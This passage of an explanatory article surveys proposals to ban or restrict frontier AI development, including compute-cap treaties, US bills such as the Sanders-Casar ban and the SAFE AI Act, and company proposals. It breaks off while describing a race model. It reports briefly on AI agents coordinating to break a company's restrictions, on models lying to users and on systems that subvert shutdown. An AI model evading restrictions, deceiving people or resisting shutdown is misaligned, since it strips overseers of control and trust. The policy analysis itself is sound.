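# Banning or restricting dangerous AI development

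## What could be limited, and for whom

Proposals to ban or restrict dangerous AI development would prohibit companies and governments from building the most capable AI systems, or allow it only within limits. Some are national laws and others are agreements between states. They concern possible future systems, including transformative AI, which could change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For years, only a small number of researchers and technologists discussed the subject. In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed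 by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that the bill came amid calls from industry and government for a pause.

A ban is a legal prohibition on doing or building something, with no way to get permission while it is in force. A moratorium, or pause, is a ban with an end date or a condition for ending it. A restriction lets development continue within limits on design, inputs, capability, speed or release.

### How a frontier model is made

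A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time its developer trains it. Making one requires specialised chips that very few firms can supply. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used in the factories. A government could therefore cap chip production, control exports or keep a register of where each chip goes. It could also restrict the data centres that house the chips, which the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) targets.

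The developer also needs data and algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers gather examples from across the internet and then filter them, sometimes to remove dangerous knowledge. A law could require such filtering or prohibit the use of some data. Algorithms, the methods by which a model learns from the data, are hard to restrict because they are ideas. But a law that ignores them may not stay effective, because a better algorithm can reach the same capability with less computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore combines a limit on the computing used for training with restrictions on research that would make the limit less effective.

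Training comes next. A model is a network of simple processing nodes, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights, or parameters. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the developer feeds the network an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Compute is the processing work used to train or run AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. Because pre-training needs so much compute and data, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it particularly sensitive to policies that affect access to either.

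Post-training then refines the model with more specialised examples and rewards for good outputs. It uses less compute than pre-training, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from this stage and from giving models more computing time when they answer. A rule that covered only pre-training would therefore miss a growing part of the progress. It would also miss distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, because it needs an existing stronger model, but it spreads capability with few resources. Some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples.

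Finally, rules could limit how a model is used. The developer can sell access to a model that stays on its own servers, or publish open weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download, run and alter. It can also keep the model in-house and use it for AI research. Using AI systems to do the research that produces more capable AI systems is called recursive self-improvement. A law about public release would not cover this, so rules on use would have to apply to work inside the company and could be enforced, for example, by checking what its chips are running.

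### The options, from most to least severe

A ban on research is the most severe option because it forbids the pursuit of knowledge, regardless of what people would build with it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists a version of this among possible measures. Authorities would identify and prohibit particular lines of algorithmic research, and perhaps also track key researchers and monitor their computers.

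A ban on an outcome allows research until it leads to a forbidden kind of system. The bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is an example. It defines superintelligence more broadly than most researchers do, and would cover systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models.

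A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would begin monitoring at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach that threshold. A hobbyist would not reach it by accident, but it is far below the scale of a frontier training run. The rule can be a duty to report, a licence requirement or a flat prohibition, such as the "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which would prevent all training runs beyond a critical size.

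Licensing requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before training, using or releasing a model. *A Narrow Path*, one of the plans that Barnett and colleagues review, ties licences to compute thresholds and makes developers justify the safety of their systems. Four of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include approval by an authority before training.

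Some restrictions aim to slow the growth of AI capability without stopping it, which is called pacing. A research compute cap limits the share of a company's compute that may go to making models more capable. A waiting period, or deployment lag, bars a company for a time from using a new model to build more capable ones. This slows recursive self-improvement but still lets customers use the model.

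A safe-design rule allows only systems that the regulator considers controllable because of how they are built, such as systems that do not pursue goals of their own. *Keep the Future Human*, another plan in Barnett and colleagues' review, takes a similar approach. It would prevent AI that is all three of autonomous, general and smarter than people, and would increase developers' liability for systems with those features.

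The mildest option is to limit release, which allows a developer to build a model but not to make it available to everyone. Under what researchers call structured access, for instance, only a limited set of users can use a potentially dangerous system, and only under controls.

The order is approximate, since a compute threshold low enough to cover university laboratories would be more restrictive in practice than a ban on superintelligence that nobody is yet close to violating.

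### Who may proceed

Proposals to limit AI development differ in how strict the limit is and whom it binds. A limit could stop everyone, or it could allow only a single national or international project to build the most capable systems, an arrangement called centralised development. A government could instead license a few developers, or let anyone build who follows the same rules. People who agree on how strict the limit should be often disagree about whom it should bind. For example, someone may want every company to stop but a supervised public project to continue, while someone else may accept strict design rules only if small firms and universities can still take part.

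Advocates of limits worry mainly about three dangers. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Barnett and colleagues trace this danger to AI systems that pursue unintended goals, and they expect it to be worse if AI systems automate AI research and leave the world little time to prepare. The second is misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example to design a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The third is concentration of power, in which whoever controls the most capable systems could use them for surveillance to entrench an authoritarian government. A limit that reduces one of these dangers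 may not reduce the others. Keeping model weights private helps against misuse but does little about a system that escapes control inside the laboratory, and a rule that leaves one company or state as the only one with the most capable systems may guard against careless rivals but make concentration of power worse.

Limits could also delay large benefits. The same assessment describes AI systems that exceed physicians' diagnostic accuracy in some simulated settings, speed up programming and help scientists with their research. How much would be lost depends on what the limit covers. The regime in *The Closing Window* would let people keep using existing systems, but they would lose what later models might have added, such as treatments found sooner or research that nobody can do yet. That loss is hard to measure, but it would be substantial if the optimists are right about what the technology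 can do. A ban on open weights would have a narrower effect, mostly on researchers and firms with few resources of their own.

### Where the choice was first posed

The argument over whether to stop a technology or steer it is older than today's AI systems. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) made the case for stopping in *Wired* magazine. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including the prospect of robots more intelligent than people. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge and that their products could copy themselves. He rejected defensive shields as either unachievable or about as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, which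 meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions. The treaties of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons later built on that decision. Joy also recalled the Baruch Plan of 1946, an early form of the one-project answer, which grew out of a proposal that states hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan. Joy admitted that verification gets harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one. This weakens his comparison with weapons treaties, because the technologies he discussed had obvious commercial uses.

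The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied the same year in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), accepting the dangers but disputing the remedy. Kurzweil argued that nanotechnology was the result of a trend towards miniaturisation across countless projects, so a government could not cancel it as it could a single project. Abandoning broad fields would deprive cancer patients of treatments and drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise. Kurzweil did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment, or a design in which replicating machines must fetch their instructions from a secure central server. Both are close to what is now a safe-design rule. As evidence that such narrow measures could suffice, Kurzweil cited computer viruses,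 whose damage amounted to much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people drew from computers.

That example is imperfect because society could learn from each virus and recover. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that an imperfectly enforced rule may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that a single breach of a ban on destructive self-replicating machines could end humanity. Bostrom also doubted that anyone could fully enforce a ban on a commercially valuable technology that needs neither rare materials nor large factories. He therefore favoured differential technological development, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others, so that vaccines, for example, come before biological weapons. The principle does not by itself favour slowing AI. At the time, Bostrom wanted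 superintelligence early because he thought people would have to face its dangers sooner or later and that it could help with other risks.

Frontier AI only partly fits Bostrom's description of a technology that cannot be banned. It has enormous commercial value, but it depends on a handful of large factories, and most current proposals rely on that dependence, which may not last. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, more actors can break an agreement and hidden facilities become harder to find.

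*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys dozens of proposals for dealing with the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. It sorts them into actions by society, external constraints (such as confining a system to a closed environment), and internal constraints (which make a system safe by its design). Actions by society include bans and regulation, as well as doing nothing, fitting AGI into existing law and markets, and enhancing human abilities.

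Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that Bostrom's principle would work in practice, because nobody knows which kinds of progress to speed up. Better communication networks might give a dangerous system more machines to take over, or might make the networks more resilient. Developing AGI early, while hardware is still primitive, might keep progress gradual, or might produce AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe. They nevertheless supported regulation, mainly because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They rejected relinquishment as unworkable, since no society had permanently given up a general, multi-use technology. That argument counts against a permanent ban on all AI, but less strongly against a pause or a ban on superintelligence that leaves other AI legal. Their discussion of relinquishment also included the idea, which has since become central, that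 governments could regulate computing power because it comes from a few expensive chip factories.

### The basic trade-off

A ban draws a clear line, which makes it easier to explain and, in principle, easier to police, but while it stands, it also gives up the benefits of what it prohibits. The line is only as clear as the definition behind it. A court can count chips more easily than it can decide whether a system matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A restriction keeps more of the benefits but requires continuing judgement about where the line lies. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses compute because it is relatively easy to define and measure, but treaty staff would still need to follow trends in AI and adjust the thresholds.

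Policymakers usually have to make decisions about dangerous AI before the evidence they need is available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may impose ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. Supporters of a ban accept the risk of acting too early. A regulator enforcing a restriction faces the dilemma again with each new model, and has to decide using tests that do not reliably predict how the model will behave in real use.

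## What the draft bans and draft rules say

Several draft treaties and bills would turn these options into law, although none had taken effect by early December 2026. They have to cover systems that nobody has built yet. Some drafts limit compute or chips instead of describing the systems themselves. Others define the forbidden system by what it could do, or let a regulator decide what is forbidden.

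### Treaties that limit compute

In November 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published an early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. Its main provision was a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. Two later drafts, both from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use the same kind of cap and add detailed rules on chips and research. MIRI has argued for years that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction.

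MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and would have to accept monitoring. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and both were only near the frontier in 2025. The drafters chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. They also expect algorithms and data to keep improving, so a model trained at the limit in a few years could be much more capable than one trained at the limit today.

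The agreement would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. A third set of rules would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing models. The agreement would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which the drafters think might take decades.

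Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of MIRI's leaders, published the second draft, *Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft has the same two thresholds and the same limit of 16 H100s, but it is more precise about what counts as training. Its definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it sets a lower cap of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for post-training. All further training of models that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, so a company could not continue to improve its current models with very large runs. But the cap applies to each run, and the wording leaves open whether several smaller runs on one model would count together. The definition excludes methods that do not change a model's weights, such as better prompting. The treaty would therefore do less about the gains developers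 now get by giving models more computing time to answer.

Under the draft, governments would seek approval for runs between the two thresholds from a new International Superintelligence Agency. Before a run begins, the government concerned would send the agency the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead. The agency could extend that period as often as it wanted, although governments could appeal against excessive delays. It could also pause a run if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. Member states would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find their larger chip clusters and move them into declared facilities.

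The two drafts differ most in who would decide. MIRI's agreement starts with an executive council of the United States and China, on the reasoning that no agreement can work without them. With only two members, neither could outvote the other. The book's treaty has a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions need a simple majority, and neither the United States nor China would have a veto over changes to the thresholds. The head of the agency could also change a threshold alone for thirty days if waiting would create a security risk. That would let the agency react quickly to a new algorithm, but it is hard to imagine either government accepting such an arrangement for a technology it considers vital to its security.

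Both drafts leave each member state to punish offenders under its own law. MIRI's agreement relies on export controls, sanctions and visa bans against other states, and on disrupting a superintelligence project as a last resort. The book's treaty would deny non-members any AI chips or chip-making equipment that could lead to superintelligence without supervision.

### A statement and a bill against superintelligence

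The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 is much shorter. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures. As quoted in MIRI's *International Agreement*, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". This is a moratorium, since it has conditions for ending. But the statement does not name anyone to decide whether scientists agree, or explain how to measure public support. People who expect safe superintelligence within five years and people who expect to oppose it for the rest of their lives can both sign it. This helps explain why it attracted so many signatures, but it also makes them weak evidence of support for any particular law. *International Agreement* presents its proposal as one way to put the statement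 into practice.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence, pause "advanced AI development" and create a licensing system. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued its rules. Companies could then resume work on models that were not superintelligent. Roll Call reported that they would have to submit plans before developing a model and get the department's final approval before releasing it to the public.

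The penalties are much harsher than in any of the other American proposals. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, a person who violated, or tried to violate, the ban or the pause could spend up to 20 years in prison. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which ordinarily means the state dissolves the company. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

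*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, justifies the bill partly by citing promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. It also says that in July 2026 more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got access to the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The incident is good evidence that a leading company could not reliably supervise its own systems, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban, because a testing or licensing law would also address poor supervision.

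### How to define superintelligence in law

The definitions in these proposals differ so much that a single model could be superintelligent under one and ordinary under another. MIRI's *International Agreement* describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It* instead calls an AI superintelligent if its abilities are so far above human ones that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a real system for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector would only have to show that a training run was too large, so in practice the treaty depends much more on its compute thresholds than on its definition.

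The Sanders-Casar bill relies more directly on its definitions. The first covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call such systems artificial general intelligence. The second, which is close to the book's definition, covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

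Models already on sale might meet the first definition. They can write software, answer medical questions and pass professional examinations at least as well as many people can. A court could find that they qualify if "a broad range" means many different tasks, but they probably do not if it means nearly everything people do with their minds, since they still fail at some things most people find easy. The result also depends on which people a court compares the model with, because a model can outperform the average adult in law and still be much worse than an experienced lawyer. The words "can easily be modified" make the definition harder to apply, because a company might sell a model that meets it only after a customer connects the model to other software or trains it further.

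The sponsors' statements differ on which systems the bill would ban. In the announcement of 3 September, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", which is a higher standard than matching it. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of possible medical breakthroughs. But in the 3 September announcement, he said that some AI models were already too powerful for anyone to control properly, and called on Congress to ban such systems immediately. Taken literally, that would include some current models, and the department would have to oversee the destruction of products that companies and the public use every day. The sponsors probably do not intend this. A clearer text could exclude existing models by name or date, or require performance above that of experts in nearly all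 fields.

Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) says a bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley would create a mandatory federal testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that do not comply. The bill's text, which Congress.wiki reproduces, also refers to matching or exceeding human cognition, but across "most" domains. This small change of wording matters because "most" means more than half, so a court could at least try to count, whereas "a broad range" has no natural minimum. Hawley's bill would also be milder on a developer whose model met the definition by accident, since the result would be more tests rather than prison.

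The Sanders-Casar bill also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three, which are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. These traits are easier to test for than general intelligence, but current models are more likely to have them. MIRI's drafters point out that today's models, especially those that reason at length before answering, already lie to users despite their developers' efforts, and some developers have been unable to rule out that their models would help with biological weapons. Unless the final law required a minimum degree of each trait, the precursor list could ban much of what is now on the market even if the definition of superintelligence did not.

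It is also unclear what would happen to a model with a forbidden trait. The September announcement listed systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban. According to the later summary by Sanders and Casar, developers would instead remove that ability under the department's supervision. A developer would therefore lose the model under the announcement's version but only have to repair it under the summary's.

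### Rules that let development continue

Three other bills in the US Congress would allow companies to keep developing frontier models under federal supervision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, which are the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

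The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. It relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June 2026. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The June draft already left a lot to interpretation. For example, the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms that the law would have to define.

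Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent evaluators, but it adds a licensing system under which a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they were deployed, including for internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline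 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

The SAFE draft is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of AI progress. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs they use to develop frontier models. It could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". According to Hashim and colleagues, the centre could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. That would stop the most complete form of recursive self-improvement. But the draft would permit such a rule, not require it, so a different administration could never issue one, or could set a bound too high to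 constrain any company.

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower because it concerns what happens after a model becomes dangerous. Companies would have to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their systems, and Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The Office of Rep. Lieu describes a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, and duties to report incidents and preserve records of them. The most important question, which companies and technologies the bill covers, is left to the department's regulations. The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lieu, would require the department to decide this within 90 days of the law's passage and then every year. Annual updates would help the law keep up with the technology but also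 give companies a yearly chance to lobby for an exemption. A shutdown power is useful mainly when someone notices the danger in time and the model still runs only on machines that its developer controls.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are working on another plan, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. In September the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. Unlike the three bills above, the plan would override state AI laws.

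### Proposals from the companies

Anthropic wrote its own draft bill and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The bill would allow the government to block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of a major disaster. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the threshold as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

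These numbers make the draft more precise than most of its rivals, but they describe the harm, not the model. An official would have to show that a disaster of a certain size was about to happen, which may be impossible before a release. A model that gives terrorists a small but real chance of killing a million people might not count as an imminent risk to anyone in particular. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the changes would concern the part that overrides state laws, which the company called "not precise enough".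 Clarifying that part would not address Hashim's objection to the high standard for blocking a model.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of principles OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that companies must keep building smarter AI but should also limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes this as a call for AI companies to agree on shared limits. The statement is notable because a leading developer accepts the principle of a limit on capability itself, while most company proposals concern only testing and release.

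The statement gives no numbers. In a commentary on it, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a measure of progress, and concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate and tends to fall as developers use more compute. But the result depends on which text the tester uses and how the model divides it into pieces, and a law would have to specify both. Post-training can also make a model far better at practical tasks without lowering its perplexity. Downes goes too far in one respect, because a limit that changes over time can still bind companies at any given moment. But it would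 do so only if someone other than the companies decided when to raise it, and the two principles do not specify who would decide.

### Four cases

The table shows how each proposal would treat the same four hypothetical cases. A leading company plans a training run well above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A university group wants to train a small model with about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which eight H100s can do in roughly three days. A researcher wants to publish a training method that gives the same results with half the compute. Finally, a company uses a powerful model, which it does not sell, to design and run AI experiments.

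| Proposal | Leading company's next training run | Small university run | Paper on more efficient training | Internal use of a model for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Illegal | Legal without approval | Probably illegal | Illegal if the research advances AI towards superintelligence |
| Treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It* | Illegal without a special exemption | Legal without approval | Probably illegal if the method suits frontier models | Probably illegal if it improves frontier methods |
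| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | On hold until the department has rules, then legal with a plan unless the model would be superintelligent | Probably legal, but the summary has no size limit | Unclear | Probably on hold at first, then unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | Legal within any bounds the regulator sets | Outside the rules for frontier models | Probably legal | Legal after testing, but the regulator could require human oversight |
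| MONITOR Act | Legal, but release needs approval | Probably outside the rules | Legal | Unclear, because approval concerns release |
| FRONTIER Act | Legal, with independent evaluation | Probably outside the rules | Legal | Unclear |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Legal if the company can shut the model down | Probably outside the rules | Legal | Legal until the government orders a slowdown or shutdown |
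| Anthropic's draft | Legal | Probably outside the rules | Legal | Legal unless it creates an imminent risk of disaster |
| OpenAI's principles | Unclear without thresholds | No rule | No rule | Unclear without thresholds |

Almost every proposal would leave small academic projects unrestricted, but slightly larger ones could face limits. A university with 200 H100s could do about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training in a month. Under the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, it would have to keep those chips in a declared facility. Before it trained a new model from scratch, its government would have to report the run and wait for the agency to respond. Using the same compute to improve an existing model would be illegal because it would exceed the limit for post-training. The American bills for frontier models would probably affect neither project.

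The treaties differ most clearly from the other drafts in how they treat the paper on efficient training. The treaty draft's definition of frontier methods includes optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model's weights), model architectures and the selection of training data. A researcher who wanted only to make a small medical model cheaper could easily discover something that also works for frontier models, and might not know this before publishing. The summary of the Sanders-Casar bill has no explicit rule on research, so whether the bill covers the paper depends on whether publishing a method counts as "advanced AI development". The SAFE draft leaves a smaller doubt, because it lets the regulator limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", and a company's algorithms are arguably an input as much as its chips are. But the rule would bind the company that used the method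 and probably not the paper's author.

The restrictions differ in how they treat internal use. Under the MONITOR Act, a company needs approval to release a model, so it might be able to use an unapproved one for years to build better models. The approval stage of the Sanders-Casar bill has a similar gap, since companies need final approval before public deployment, but its department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and see the plans for each new model in advance. The SAFE draft closes the gap most directly by requiring tests before internal deployment. On internal use, a bill that restricts AI may therefore be stricter in practice than the licensing part of a bill that bans it.

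The drafts overlap further, since both treaty drafts contain a licensing system for medium-sized training runs and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government stop a particular model completely. They differ more clearly in who has to prove what. Under the treaties, no evidence from a single company would make a frontier run legal, because the whole regime would have to change or the council would have to vote for an exemption. Under the MONITOR Act, a company has to obtain approval before release. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to prove that a disaster is imminent. These differences matter most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, because the treaties and the MONITOR Act would then keep it off the market, while Anthropic's draft would let it through.

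### Objections and replies

Critics of bans object that the definitions are vague and that the public would lose valuable technology. Vague wording is a serious problem when the penalty is 20 years in prison. Cautious companies might abandon harmless products because they cannot tell what is banned. Bolder ones could argue in court that the ban does not cover their systems because they fail to match people at some task. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

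The treaty drafters have a good reply to the objection about vagueness, because a compute threshold gives developers a number they can check before they begin. But the threshold would also ban many models that are nowhere near superintelligent. The drafters' reply about lost benefits is that people would keep today's models and the council could allow exceptions. The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It mentions medical technology and self-driving vehicles as possible exceptions, each of which would need a two-thirds majority of the council, or ten of its 15 governments. Getting that approval for a large medical model would be slow even if no government used its vote to bargain over something else.

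MIRI's *International Agreement* lists several drawbacks of a ban: the loss of useful AI capabilities, the end of the American lead, the risk of leaking sensitive information to inspectors, and losses for industry and financial markets. It argues that a ban is worthwhile despite these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Someone who accepts that estimate, and who thinks a long delay would reduce the danger, has a strong reason to support a ban. Someone who puts the risk at one in 100,000 could reasonably conclude that the delay to medical treatments alone would cause more deaths than the ban would prevent. A person who accepts the higher estimate could reach the same conclusion if they doubt that researchers would make much progress on safety while they cannot train new frontier models.

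Another problem with a national ban is that other countries could continue. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. MIRI's drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The Sanders-Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, but its domestic pause would not depend on them. Its supporters can reply that the United States would be more convincing in negotiations if it had already paused.

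The main objections to restrictions are that they would start too late and depend too much on the regulator. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. At the current speed of AI development, a company could train and replace several generations of models in that time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, which partly answers the objection. But most of the testing system that would show when to use this power would not yet be in force, so for the first 18 months officials would have to rely on what companies told them and on whatever tests the government already ran. Congress could reduce this problem by bringing the testing rules into force first and the more complicated standards later.

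The dependence on judgement is harder to remove. A regulator may lack expertise, come under pressure from the companies it supervises or follow the wishes of a president who wants to win a race with China. Supporters of restrictions can reply that a regulator can correct a mistaken rule much faster than Congress can amend a law, and that rigid limits soon become outdated in a field that changes every few months. They can also point out that the treaties would need regulators too, to adjust the thresholds, decide which research was too dangerous and, eventually, judge whether superintelligence had become safe enough to build. A ban requires fewer of these decisions in its first years, when any run above the threshold is illegal, but the decision to end it would be more consequential than granting any single licence.

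## Formal models of racing, delay and regulation

Whether any of these drafts would reduce risk depends on how developers would respond and what society would gain from a delay. Economists and game theorists have studied both with mathematical models. In race models, rival developers choose how careful to be, while in timing models a single decision-maker chooses when to go ahead with a valuable but dangerous technology.

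### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

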